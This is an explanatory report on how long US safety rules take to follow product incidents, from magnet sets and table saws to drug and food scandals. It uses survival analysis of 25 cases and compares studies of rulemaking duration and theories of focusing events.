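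| Period | Status of magnet sets | Estimated cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | On sale until the crackdown of 2012 | 2,300 |
| 2014–2016 | Rule announced, then in force | 1,300 |
| 2017–2021 | No rule | 2,400 |

Poison-centre records show the same pattern, but the change looks much larger. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Calls to Poison Centers about High-Powered Magnets Increased by 444%* (2021) reports that yearly cases fell by 33% once the sets were off the market and rose by 444% after the ban ended, while the emergency-room estimate rose by about 85%. Calls to a poison centre depend on whether parents and doctors think to ring, so the emergency-room estimate is safer to use.

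Even with the hospital figures, the effect of the rule can't be separated from that of the 2012 agreements. In about three-quarters of the estimated cases, the record did not identify the product. But the sharp rise in cases after 2016 is hard to explain without the magnets' return to the market. Hobby groups later argued, however, that children had been swallowing more small objects of every kind, and the court pointed out that magnet cases had started rising earlier.

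Changes in the market had also made case-by-case enforcement harder. In 2012 a few companies supplied shops, but by 2018 the sets sold mainly online. Of 69 internet sellers counted late that year, only nine still offered them in 2020. New sellers, often based in China or Hong Kong, had replaced many of the others. A recall covers one company's product, and an imitation can appear the next week.

Commission staff recommended work on new limits in June 2020, three and a half years after the ruling. The commission proposed a second rule in January 2022 and published the final version on 21 September. This time it counted only injuries it could clearly tie to the products in question, and estimated that they cost society $51.8 million a year. The rule would cost consumers and sellers between $2 million and $35 million. It also exempted magnets sold solely to schools, researchers and industry,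 which addressed the court's complaint about teachers.

Industry groups sued again, arguing among other things that the commission had given too little weight to voluntary standards. The commission had examined six of them, according to the Tenth Circuit's opinion in *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025). Some set the same strength limit but only for toys or certain children's jewellery, and others relied on warning labels, which don't help once the magnets are separated from their packaging. Even with full compliance, most magnet sets for people aged 14 and over would have had no strength limit. The court upheld the rule on 3 March 2025.

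That opinion incorrectly states that nearly 10% of the children in a study of about 600 cases died. The study's 9.6% figure is the share who suffered complications, such as a perforated bowel.

The lag for magnet sets was under three years if measured to the first rule, but almost 11 years if measured to the rule that lasted. The first rule was in force for less than 20 months, and then no federal limit applied to sets for adults until October 2022. The publication date of any recent rule is therefore a provisional endpoint until the legal challenges are over, which can take two years or more, as it did for the first magnet rule.

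### Table saws

Table saw users push wood by hand past a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. According to the National Consumers League, a campaign group quoted in Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*, the blades injure an estimated 54,850 Americans a year, 4,000 of whom lose a finger or other body part. The group puts the cost to society at more than $4 billion.

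A device that prevents most serious table saw injuries has existed since 1999. Stephen Gass's invention, SawStop, passes a weak electrical signal through the blade. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and a brake stops it within a few thousandths of a second, so the user usually gets only a small cut. Gass and his partners tried to license the device to the big tool companies without success. On 15 April 2003 they petitioned the commission to require this kind of protection on every table saw.

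The commission granted the petition in July 2006 but lost its quorum a few days later and could not publish the first notice. That notice came out on 11 October 2011. In May 2017 the commission proposed a rule under which a blade could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that approached it at one metre per second. It published a revised proposal in November 2023.

Opponents had serious arguments. In 2017 the commission itself expected that the price of the cheapest saws could more than double. SawStop's owners had asked for the rule and held many patents on the technology, so rivals feared having to pay them or leave the market. In 2024 the company offered to give up one key patent if the rule took effect. In January of that year, the SBA Office of Advocacy complained in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that the commission had still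 not properly estimated the effect on small businesses.

Manufacturers also relied on the voluntary standard, which by 2010 required better blade guards. The commission's 2017 analysis found no clear fall in injuries since then, perhaps because many users take the guards off. That finding should have been enough to meet the voluntary-standard test, but the commission took years to collect the evidence.

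The table saw rule ended without a court ruling when the commission announced on 20 August 2025 that it was dropping it (Woodworking Network, *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*). Acting chairman Peter Feldman said in CPSC's announcement that the agency would not spend its resources on rules that reduce consumer choice or favour foreign competitors. He was speaking about several rules at once, but the remark about foreign competitors could apply to SawStop, which has belonged to a German group since 2017.

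The Federal Register (2025) published the formal withdrawal on 29 September 2025. If the commission returns to the subject, it will have to publish a new proposal. The same notice ended a rulemaking on off-road vehicles that had begun in 2009 and a 2024 proposal to ban certain aerosol dusters, which some people inhale to get high. These two are censored cases, as is the table saw rulemaking.

### The commission in 2026

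The commission can still set standards, ban products and order recalls, but the president now has much more control over it. Congress gave it five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, whom a president could remove only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed three of them, all Democrats. A district judge reinstated them, but the Supreme Court then let the dismissals stand while the case went on.

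In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Federal Trade Commission commissioners' protections against removal without cause were unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court also overruled the 1935 precedent that had supported those protections. The Tenth Circuit had relied on that precedent in 2025 when it rejected the magnet sellers' argument that the CPSC's structure was unlawful.

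Bicycle Retailer and Industry News reported that an appeals court upheld the three CPSC dismissals on 22 September 2026 (*Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members*, 2026) and that the district judge closed the case on 30 November (*Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026).

Feldman was the only commissioner for about a year, until Karen Sessions took office on 19 August 2026. Brien Lorenze's arrival in September restored the quorum, and three of the five seats are now filled. The agency is moving toward deregulation. On 21 September, CPSC (2026) announced that it had removed several old provisions from its regulations, though it says existing protections are unchanged. Feldman voted for the button battery standard in 2023, so he does not oppose every new rule. But a rule that takes a decade now has to last through several presidents, any of whom can replace the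 people writing it.

This affected the timing of a proposed standard for the lithium-ion batteries in electric bikes and scooters, which can cause deadly fires. The commissioners approved the proposal in spring 2025 and sent it for publication. The Senate Commerce Committee complained in a letter that by 23 June the Federal Register's website showed only a note that its director had withdrawn the proposal. It was published on 24 June 2026. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News attributes part of the delay to a new procedure that Trump created by executive order. The comment period closed on 24 August, two weeks before the commission regained its quorum.

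## What base rate do these cases give when failures are counted?

In the drug, device, food and consumer product cases, 20 incidents were followed by a binding rule, with a median lag of 24 months. Counting five more incidents that had no rule by 5 December 2026 raises the median to about 31 months, and adding eight other unfinished cases raises it to seven years. The base rate depends heavily on how many failures a forecaster finds.

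### Twenty-five incidents in one table

The table lists each incident once, with the first binding rule that followed it, so it omits later rules such as the 1996 inspection rule after Jack in the Box. It includes the first magnet rule, although a court struck it down. If only the year or season of the start is known, the lag runs from the middle of that period. Off-road vehicles, aerosol dusters and e-bike batteries had no single dated incident, so their lags run from the rulemaking and look too short.

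| Incident | Count starts | Enactment date | Type | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol poisonings | 29 September 1982 | 5 November 1982 | Agency rule | 1 |
| Thalidomide | 15 July 1962 | 10 October 1962 | Statute | 3 |
| ConAgra ground beef | Summer 2002 | October 2002 | Agency order | 3 |
| *The Jungle* | 26 February 1906 | 30 June 1906 | Statute | 4 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | 11 October 1937 | 25 June 1938 | Statute | 8 |
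| Contaminated steroid injections | 4 October 2012 | 27 November 2013 | Statute | 14 |
| Lead in toys | 13 June 2007 | 14 August 2008 | Statute | 14 |
| Jack in the Box | 18 January 1993 | 28 March 1994 | Agency rule | 14 |
| Button batteries | 17 December 2020 | 16 August 2022 | Statute | 20 |
| Dalkon Shield | May 1974 | 28 May 1976 | Statute | 24 |
| Peanut products | January 2009 | 4 January 2011 | Statute | 24 |
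| Capsule poisonings of 1986 | 1986 | 2 February 1989 | Agency rule | about 31 |
| Small magnets | 10 November 2011 | 3 October 2014 | Agency rule | 35 |
| Vioxx | 30 September 2004 | 27 September 2007 | Statute | 36 |
| Spinach | 14 September 2006 | 4 January 2011 | Statute | 52 |
| PIP breast implants (EU) | End of March 2010 | 5 April 2017 | Statute | 84 |
| Pelvic mesh | 20 October 2008 | 5 January 2016 | Agency order | 87 |
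| Sudafed poisonings | February 1991 | 4 November 1998 | Agency rule | 93 |
| Ephedra | 10 April 1996 | 11 February 2004 | Agency rule | 94 |
| L-tryptophan | 11 November 1989 | 25 June 2007 | Agency rule | 211 |
| Cyclospora in lettuce | Summer 2026 | None so far | | more than 5 |
| E-bike batteries | Spring 2025 | None so far | | more than 19 |
| Aerosol dusters | 2024 | None so far | | more than 29 |
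| Off-road vehicles | 2009 | None so far | | more than 209 |
| Table saws | 15 April 2003 | None so far | | more than 283 |

The median lag is 20 months for the 11 statutes and 35 months for the nine agency rules and orders. Part of the difference comes from how cases get onto the list. An agency that starts a rule and abandons it usually leaves a record, such as a published proposal. When Congress ignores an incident altogether, there may be no bill to find, so its failures rarely enter a table like this one.

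### Why the median misleads

People remember many disasters because a law followed. The FDA's summary of the laws it enforces introduces the 1938 Act with a poisonous elixir and the 1962 amendments with thalidomide, and it links the 1976 device law to a Senate finding about faulty devices (FDA). A collection of incidents drawn from histories of regulation will therefore include few that didn't lead to a law.

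Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that four out of ten scandals produced a law within two years. If textbooks fifty years later describe only those four, a forecaster who relies on them will expect the next scandal to produce a law within two years, even though only 40% of the scandals led to one that quickly.

Hazards that produce no famous event are the easiest to miss. *Held Back* (Gosselar 2008), a report for Public Citizen, describes the Consumer Product Safety Commission's work on fires that start in or spread through sheets and blankets. The commission estimated that these fires killed 440 people a year. It began work on a rule in about October 2001 and had not proposed one by early 2008. By comparison, the Tylenol rule took 37 days and followed seven deaths.

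Even a rulemaking that began after a well-known disaster can be withdrawn with little notice. A press release published by Common Dreams (2017) lists, among the rules withdrawn in 2017, a mine safety rulemaking on the hazards behind the 2010 Upper Big Branch explosion, which killed 29 coal miners in West Virginia. According to the release, notices of such withdrawals rarely appear in the Federal Register.

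### Counting the incidents still without a rule

Leaving out the five incidents without a rule makes governments look quicker to regulate than they are. Inventing a lag for them would be no better, since nobody knows when a rule will come. The Kaplan-Meier method, published in 1958, uses only the minimum lag for each of these censored cases, which is the time that has passed so far without a rule. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

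The method estimates S(t), the share of incidents still without a rule after t months:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

Here d is the number of rules arriving at a given time, and n is the number of incidents still without a rule just before that time. The product runs over every time up to t at which a rule arrived. A censored case counts in n up to its minimum lag, then drops out without counting as a success or a failure.

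At month 1, one of the 25 incidents leads to a rule, so S falls to 24/25, or 0.96. At month 3, two of the remaining 24 lead to rules, and S falls to 0.96 × 22/24, or 0.88. One more rule at month 4 lowers it to 0.84. The lettuce outbreak leaves the count at month 5 because its outcome after that is not yet known, so the rule at month 8 is one out of 20 instead of one out of 21.

| Month | Case dropped since previous row | Waiting (n) | Rules arriving (d) | S(t) |
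|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 25 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 3 | | 24 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | | 22 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 8 | Lettuce | 20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 14 | | 19 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 20 | E-bike batteries | 15 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 24 | | 14 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 31 | Aerosol dusters | 11 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 35 | | 10 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 36 | | 9 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 52 | | 8 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 84 | | 7 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 87 | | 6 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 93 | | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
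| 94 | | 4 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 211 | Off-road vehicles | 2 | 1 | 0.07 |

The median is month 31, the first month at which S falls to 0.5 or below, so the correction adds about seven months to the simple median of 24.

The correction is much larger for agency rules alone. If all five open cases count as waiting for an agency, the agency median rises from 35 months to 87. The statute median stays at 20 months because the table has no failed statutes to count.

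Twenty-five incidents are too few to estimate any of these medians precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the 31-month median runs from about 14 months to about seven years, and it accounts only for chance, not for how the cases were chosen. The list leaves out mad cow disease and the Boeing 737 MAX because they were used earlier to explain the definitions. Adding just these two cases, with lags of 20 days and nine days, would bring the corrected median back to 24 months.

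The sample is also entirely American except for the PIP implants. The table omits state and local law, which came before federal rules on ephedra and sealed medicine containers. The cases span 120 years, and the two 1906 laws predate the procedures that agencies follow today.

The method also can't count incidents that nobody listed. Gosselar's report lists seven rules that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had been working on since 2004 or earlier and had not published by the end of February 2008, which gives a way to test how much that matters. The rules covered upholstered furniture, bedclothes, cigarette lighters, clothing, bed rails, crib slats and baby bath seats, and the commission had spent an average of 9.6 years on each. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2014) describes an eighth case, window-blind cords, which can strangle children. The commission had worked with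 the industry on a voluntary standard since 1994, but by September 2014 no standard dealt adequately with the danger.

Adding these eight cases, each censored at the date of the report describing it, raises the median lag from 31 months to 84, the first month in which S is below 0.5.

Seven years is probably too long an estimate for incidents like those in the table. Gosselar chose the seven rules because they were unfinished, so the quick ones from the same period are missing, which is the opposite of the bias in the famous cases. The clocks also start when the commission began studying a hazard, which need not have been in the news. Some of these products have probably had rules since, because in 2008 Congress ordered mandatory standards for cribs and other infant products. On strict statistical grounds, the eight cases deserve almost no weight, since each made the list only by having already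 lasted for years. They still show that a different but defensible way of collecting cases can more than double the median.

### The chance that no rule ever comes

The Kaplan-Meier calculation assumes that a case that drops out has the same prospects as the cases still waiting. That is reasonable for the lettuce outbreak, which is only a few months old, but doubtful for table saws, because the commission formally abandoned that rule in 2025. Some incidents will never lead to a rule, and a single curve represents them poorly.

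It is clearer to separate two questions, whether a rule ever comes and how long it takes if it does:

P(rule by t) = p × F(t)

In this formula, p is the chance that any rule ever comes, and F(t) is the share of eventual rules that have arrived by time t. Of the 20 incidents with a rule, 5 (25%) had one within one year, 11 (55%) within two years, 14 (70%) within three and 15 (75%) within five. Two of the 11 rules arrived almost exactly at the two-year mark. These percentages are a rough estimate of F, and probably a little too high, because very slow rules prompted by recent incidents haven't arrived yet.

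| Chance that a rule ever comes (p) | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 55% | 70% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 44% | 56% | 60% |
| 50% | 13% | 28% | 35% | 38% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% | 7% | 8% |

The simple median of 24 months corresponds to the top row. Halving p halves every number in a row, so an error in p matters at least as much as an error in speed. If p is below 50%, there is no median lag, because most incidents never lead to a rule.

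The formula also shows how to revise a forecast as time passes without a rule. The chance that one will still come is p × (1 − F(t)) / (1 − p × F(t)). After three years without a rule, a forecaster who started at 80% should be at about 55%, one who started at 50% at 23%, and one who started at 20% at 7%.

It is hard to estimate p. In the table, 20 of 25 incidents (80%) led to a rule, but that is almost certainly too high because people are more likely to remember disasters that led to rules. Gosselar's count for the Consumer Product Safety Commission gives a much lower figure. Between 1990 and 2007 the commission issued 38 mandatory rules and took part in writing 390 voluntary standards, so about 9% of the standards were binding. From 2004 to 2007 there were three mandatory rules and 141 voluntary standards, or 2% binding. But these are shares of standards, not of incidents. Many of the hazards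 never made national news, a voluntary standard was sometimes enough, and the 1981 law required the commission to prefer one.

For an incident that makes national headlines, p is probably between 9% and 80%, which gives a 5% to 44% chance of a rule within two years. To narrow that range, a researcher would have to list incidents before knowing what followed, for example by taking every product scandal on the front pages in certain years, and then trace them all. The estimate would then need adjusting for the features of the particular incident.

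Politics can affect whether an agency finishes a rule it has begun. In *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*, O'Connell (2008) studied ten agencies between 1983 and 2002 using the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules. Other things being equal, agencies withdrew about twice as many rules after party control of Congress changed. This estimate is uncertain and only just statistically significant, and the data include only a few such changes. A change of party in the White House had no clear effect, although cabinet departments withdrew unusually many rules in 2001 and 2002, after George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton.

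### How long agencies take to write a rule

Much larger data sets exist for one part of the lag, the time an agency spends writing a rule. They are a useful check on F when an agency already has the legal power to act. But the published averages range from about a year to more than seven years, mostly because the researchers measured different things.

The manufacturing standards for dietary supplements, the slowest rule in the table of incidents, show how much the measured lag depends on the starting point. They came out 17.6 years after the L-tryptophan warning. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), that was 10.3 years after the FDA started work on the rule and 4.3 years after it published the proposal. The FDA therefore started work more than seven years after the warning.

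GAO examined 16 rules that four agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took about four years on average from the start of work, ranging from under one year to nearly 14. The chart's printed totals match the sum of the stages for all but two rules, those on vehicle data recorders and on drug labels for doctors. Those two totals are too low, so the figures below use the corrected sums.

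| Source | Rules covered | Clock starts | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2009 | 16 rules from four agencies | Agency begins work | mean 4.3 years, median 3.4 years |
| | The same 16 rules | Proposal | mean 20 months, median 12.5 months |
| Public Citizen, 2016 | Rules with large economic effects | Shortly before first entry in the Unified Agenda | mean 2.4 years, and 3.8 years in early 2016 |
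| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First entry in the Unified Agenda | median 401 days |
| Yackee and Yackee | Rules from many agencies | Proposal | mean 18 months, median 12 months |
| O'Connell, 2008 | Rules from ten agencies, 1983–2003 | Proposal | mean 8 to 25 months, depending on the agency |
| GAO, 2012 | 58 workplace safety standards, 1981–2010 | First public notice of work | mean 93 months |
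| | The same 58 standards | Proposal | mean 39 months |

Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee tested the claim that procedure has made rulemaking "ossified", or hopelessly slow. Their 2012 paper, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined the volume and speed of federal rules from 1950 to 1990. The medians in the table come from their later study, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* They found that agencies typically finish "in remarkably little time", and that only about one rule in ten takes more than three years.

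GAO's 16 rules took about as long as those in Yackee and Yackee when measured from the proposal, with a median of 12.5 months against 12 and a mean of 20 months against 18. GAO's average is four years because it also counts the time before the public sees a proposal, which is most of the total. Agencies told GAO that this early stage has no fixed length or clear beginning.

Means are also well above medians, because a few rules take extremely long. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that 46% of the 361 major rules it studied took less than a year, while 11% took more than five. Major rules are those that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) uses the mean, which the slowest rules pull upward. Public Citizen wants more protective rules and Cato wants fewer, and each chose the statistic that suited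 its case.

Public Citizen and Cato also treated the quickest rules differently. Public Citizen dropped rules that agencies had finished well before listing them, while Cato counted 22 such "instantaneous" rules. Leaving them out raises Cato's median from 401 to 440 days, so they explain little of the gap, and the choice between mean and median explains more. American Action Forum's *On Midnight Regulation*, written by another critic of heavy regulation, objects that Public Citizen moved every start date back by three months and assumed that the agenda always came out on 1 April and 1 October, when it often came out later.

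The agency matters at least as much as the method. The FDA's median from proposal to final rule was 24 months in the Yackees' data, twice the overall median. In O'Connell's data, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, was the slowest of the ten, with a mean of 761 days, while the Commerce Department averaged 244. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is slower still. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to issue a standard, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

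Nearly all these averages have the same flaw as the simple median, because they cover only rules that agencies finished. When GAO calculated OSHA's average in 2012, it left out the limit on silica dust, which OSHA had been working on since 1997 and hadn't finished. A Kaplan-Meier calculation would have included those 15 years. OSHA completed the rule by June 2016, after more than 19 years, according to Public Citizen.

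Researchers know more about how long rules take than about why. Public Citizen found that economically significant rules with an extra early round of public comments took 4.4 years on average, about twice as long as those without. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) notes that the extra round may cause the delay, or agencies may use it for rules that are already complicated or contentious. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) similarly cautions against blaming White House review on the basis of individual cases. It cites a 1992 study of 150 environmental rules that found barely any link between the review and a rule's total duration. In 2025 the review typically took about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, a small part of a process that often lasts years.

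Potter argues in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* that agencies deliberately move some rules quickly and let others wait. Nine of OSHA's 58 standards had a timetable set by Congress or a court, and they took 55 months on average, against about 100 for the rest. O'Connell reports from joint work with Jacob Gersen that deadlines appear to shorten rulemaking, and that a change of party control in Congress or the White House after the proposal lengthens it. Congress probably sets deadlines for rules it cares about, so the deadlines may not be the only reason those rules move faster.

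Agencies can also skip the proposal, as the FDA did after the Tylenol deaths. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the most recent count, found that agencies issued 128 of the 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025, or about 11%, without first proposing them. But 55 of those responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. Outside the pandemic years, federal agencies together issued between two and ten a year, on subjects that included visas, pensions and veterans' services. A forecast of an emergency safety rule within weeks is therefore a forecast of something agencies rarely do, even though they have the power.

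## Which features of an incident go with a fast rule?

Rules have come fastest when nobody disputed the cause of the harm and a remedy already existed, whether a bill before Congress or a fix that companies could buy. Neither condition is enough by itself. In the 1930s, a weight-loss drug blinded people while a drug reform bill was before Congress, but the bill did not pass until a different medicine killed more than 100 people in a few weeks.

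### Theories of how disasters change policy

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The term comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy. Kingdon concluded that a new policy needs a problem that officials recognise, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood at the same time. These develop largely independently. When they coincide, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and someone has to use it to present the proposal as a solution to the problem. On this account, a disaster makes officials recognise a problem, but it doesn't provide a workable proposal and may not create a favourable political mood.

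Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, limits the term "focusing event" to events that are rare and harmful, hit a particular place or community, and become known to officials and the public at the same time. The Tylenol poisonings fit this definition well, but Vioxx and pelvic mesh fit it badly, because specialists had worried about both for years before most patients heard anything. Birkland thinks even an event that fits doesn't guarantee change, though it can break a deadlock or speed up something already under way. Afterwards, advocates hurry to link their proposal to the disaster, while opponents try to slow the process until people start considering the cost.

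Birkland's *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which all happen in one place on one day. The place can matter as much as the damage. Birkland thinks the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill had so much influence partly because it happened in Alaska, which Americans thought of as pristine, and because television could show oil on the wilderness as the spill unfolded. The same spill in an industrial harbour might have looked like more pollution on an already dirty coast.

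Kingdon's account explains change better than it explains decades without change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) discusses it alongside the "policy monopoly", an idea from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in which stable arrangements control both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. The patent-medicine makers before 1906, with newspapers that depended on their advertising, look like an example.

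Many scholars tell a simpler story, in which a tragedy outrages the public and the outrage forces politicians to regulate. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) call this the tragedy narrative and test it on the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which followed the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. The Act is a good test because the elixir was only one of several products maiming Americans at the time.

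### The elixir and the drugs that brought no law

Daniel Carpenter's later book, *Reputation and Power*, gives much of the credit for the rule to officials who knew what they wanted from the disaster, not to the deaths alone. Henry Wallace, the agriculture secretary, was responsible for the FDA and for the official report on the elixir. Gaw's *Drugs that will take little lives*, which draws on Carpenter's book and other sources, recounts that the report used a mother's letter and a photograph of her child, and presented the deaths as avoidable. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book, adds that Wallace circulated photographs of the dead girl, who was six and white, and that FDA officials argued for a system of licensing new drugs.

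The picture was chosen deliberately, or was at least convenient. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the toll at 71 adults and 34 children, and some of the adults had been taking the drug for gonorrhoea. Ballentine quotes the mother's letter to President Roosevelt, which describes a little girl called Joan screaming with pain and asks for action against "drugs that will take little lives".

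Most articles in drug trade magazines blamed either doctors or manufacturers, according to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Sulfanilamide and the Food Drug and Cosmetic Act*. When Wallace claimed that pharmacists had begged God's forgiveness on bended knee, *American Druggist* replied that a doctor had prescribed the medicine. It probably helped Wallace that these responses didn't defend the existing law. If a careless manufacturer was at fault, requiring manufacturers to test their drugs was an obvious response.

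Good storytelling had failed to get a law passed before, though. The FDA had started its Chamber of Horrors exhibition in 1933, and the agency's *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) lists some of the exhibits. Koremlu, a hair-removal cream that contained a rat poison, sold more than 120,000 jars within a year. One 26-year-old user reportedly lost her teeth, her eyesight and the ability to walk. Some sweets had lead trinkets hidden inside, and a growing number of children choked to death on them. Both products were legal, and the bill that would have changed the law remained stalled.

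Dinitrophenol is the closest comparison with the elixir. It was an industrial chemical used in munitions that also caused weight loss. Doctors at Stanford University published the first clinical study of it as a slimming drug in 1933. Within a year, according to *2,4 Dinitrophenol as Medicine*, well over 100,000 people had taken it, many apparently without a prescription or medical supervision. It caused cataracts and fatal blood disorders. Colman writes in *Dinitrophenol and obesity* that thousands of people suffered irreversible harm before mainstream doctors abandoned it. The FDA could do nothing because the law treated slimming aids as cosmetics, which it could not regulate.

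The reform bill, which would have covered the drug, entered the Senate in June 1933 and was already pending while the drug was harming people. The evidence clearly showed that the drug was causing cataracts, but this made little difference to the bill.

Cinchophen, a remedy for rheumatic pain, damaged the liver. Rabinowitz (1930), in *Atrophy of the Liver Due to Cinchophen Preparations*, counted 50 cases and 25 deaths, nearly all reported in a little over four years, and thought that many more had gone unreported. No federal law followed these deaths either.

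The elixir killed more people than doctors had recorded for either drug. For dinitrophenol, Astral Codex Ten's *Shilling For Big Mitochondria* cites an estimate of only 5 to 10 deaths in the 1930s, but doubts that anyone was counting properly. The elixir's higher toll may explain part of the difference, but the timing looks at least as important. Its victims died within about two months of its first shipment, from one product with one maker, so newspapers could report the deaths as a single event. The other drugs' victims went blind or died one at a time, over years, after taking pills from many sellers. Some had taken a risk to lose weight, so they may have received less sympathy than a child who took the elixir for a sore throat.

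The elixir disaster opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, and the FDA used it to draw attention to older cases too. Commissioner Walter Campbell's public statement on the disaster, which Ballentine reprints, also cited people blinded or killed by dinitrophenol, liver deaths from cinchophen, and poisonings from thyroid and radium preparations. Campbell argued that such cases would keep happening until Congress passed a law.

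### Testing the features against the cases

The 25 incidents from the base-rate calculation allow a rough test of five features. The medians are calculated as before, with incidents without a rule treated as censored.

| Feature | Incidents with it | Median lag with it | Median lag without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill on the subject was already before Congress (statutes only) | 4 of 11 | 4 months | 24 months |
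| An agency already had the power to act | 13 of 25 | 87 months | 20 months |
| Nobody seriously disputed the cause (*The Jungle* left out) | 19 of 24 | 24 months | 84 months |
| Children were the best-known victims | 6 of 25 | 14 months | 52 months |
| The victims fell ill or died within months of each other | 11 of 25 | 24 months | 36 months |

**A pending bill** goes with the largest gap in proportion. Congress already had a bill pending at the time of the elixir, thalidomide and *The Jungle*, and laws followed within eight months. In the fourth case, the Dalkon Shield, a law took two years even though the Senate passed a device bill twice. Counting dinitrophenol, which never got its own law, weakens the pattern further. Some of the other seven subjects may also have had a minor bill in committee, which would blur the comparison.

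A pending bill spares Congress the drafting and much of the bargaining, but a bill that has waited for years is usually being blocked by somebody. We should therefore expect mixed results, depending on whether the incident gets the opponents to give way. The elixir deaths did, but the device bill ran into trouble in the House, where the Dalkon Shield seems to have created interest more than urgency.

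**Existing powers** seem to go with slower rules, but they can't be the cause of the delay. The comparison is unfair because the table includes rules that agencies abandoned but no failures by Congress. The agency cases range from about a month for Tylenol to nearly eight years for the Sudafed poisonings, and table saws got no rule at all. An agency that already has legal power can make a rule very quickly, but having that power doesn't make a fast rule likely.

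The fast agency actions also had easy remedies. Seals for medicine packages were already on the market in 1982. After the ConAgra beef recall, the inspection service only had to tell plants to redo safety plans they already had. When the remedy was a new kind of saw or a ban on a popular type of capsule, the agency faced opposition.

**An undisputed cause** is probably the most useful of the five features for a forecaster, because it is visible early. The slow group is the Dalkon Shield, Vioxx, PIP implants, pelvic mesh and ephedra. In each case, regulators or companies could argue for months or years about how much harm the product had done. But the slow group's median depends heavily on how *The Jungle* is classified. It doesn't clearly fit either group, since there was little evidence that the meat was poisoning people on a large scale. Putting it in the slow group lowers that group's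 median from 84 months to 36.

Rules can also be delayed when the cause of an injury is obvious, as with fingers cut off by table saws.

**Child victims** go with faster rules, and this holds among the incidents with an undisputed cause, where the medians are again 14 months with child victims and 52 without. This is plausible, since few members of Congress want to vote against a law named after a dead toddler. But children can also die for years without a rule, as they did from lead trinkets in sweets and from window-blind cords, which were still strangling children two decades after work on a voluntary standard began. Adding those cords and three other nursery hazards that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had left unresolved in 2008 raises the median for incidents with child victims from 14 months to 20.

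Deaths **close together in time** sped up rules less than the contrast between the elixir and dinitrophenol suggests. Clusters get attention quickly, as the Cyclospora outbreak did, but after several of them the rule had to wait until legislators passed a statute and an agency then wrote the details.

Two features are too hard to code for the table. One is **a single identifiable maker**, which can speed up a rule or slow it down. The press and Congress have a company to blame, as they did with Massengill in 1937 and the Massachusetts compounding pharmacy in 2012. But the rest of the industry can also blame that company to argue against a rule, as supplement companies could after the L-tryptophan deaths.

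The other feature is **an industry that wants a uniform rule**. Drug companies wanted one in 1982 and 2013, as some national food firms had before 1906, to avoid different state or local rules. The federal rules took one to 14 months. The toolmakers faced no comparable threat over table saws and feared paying a rival for its patents. Industry support may matter more than any row in the table. This is hard to check, though, because companies often support a rule only once they think they can't avoid one.

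The **death toll at home** is a weak predictor. Thalidomide caused 17 known cases of birth defects in the United States, and Congress acted in 87 days. *Part III* of FDA's agency history describes it as a disaster that the country "narrowly averted". The near miss was enough because the damage abroad showed Americans what they had avoided. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that activists used to argue for controls on a technology, includes the cloning of Dolly the sheep. The cloning hurt nobody, but it helped turn Europeans against a different technology, genetically modified food.

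### Mass shootings and state gun laws

All of these product cases made the list only because somebody remembered the incident. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, avoided this problem by listing 169 American mass shootings between 1989 and 2014, regardless of what happened next. A shooting counted if it killed at least four people, at least three of them unrelated to the gunman, and had nothing to do with gangs or other crime. They also collected every gun bill in the 50 state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, which came to 20,409 bills and 3,199 laws.

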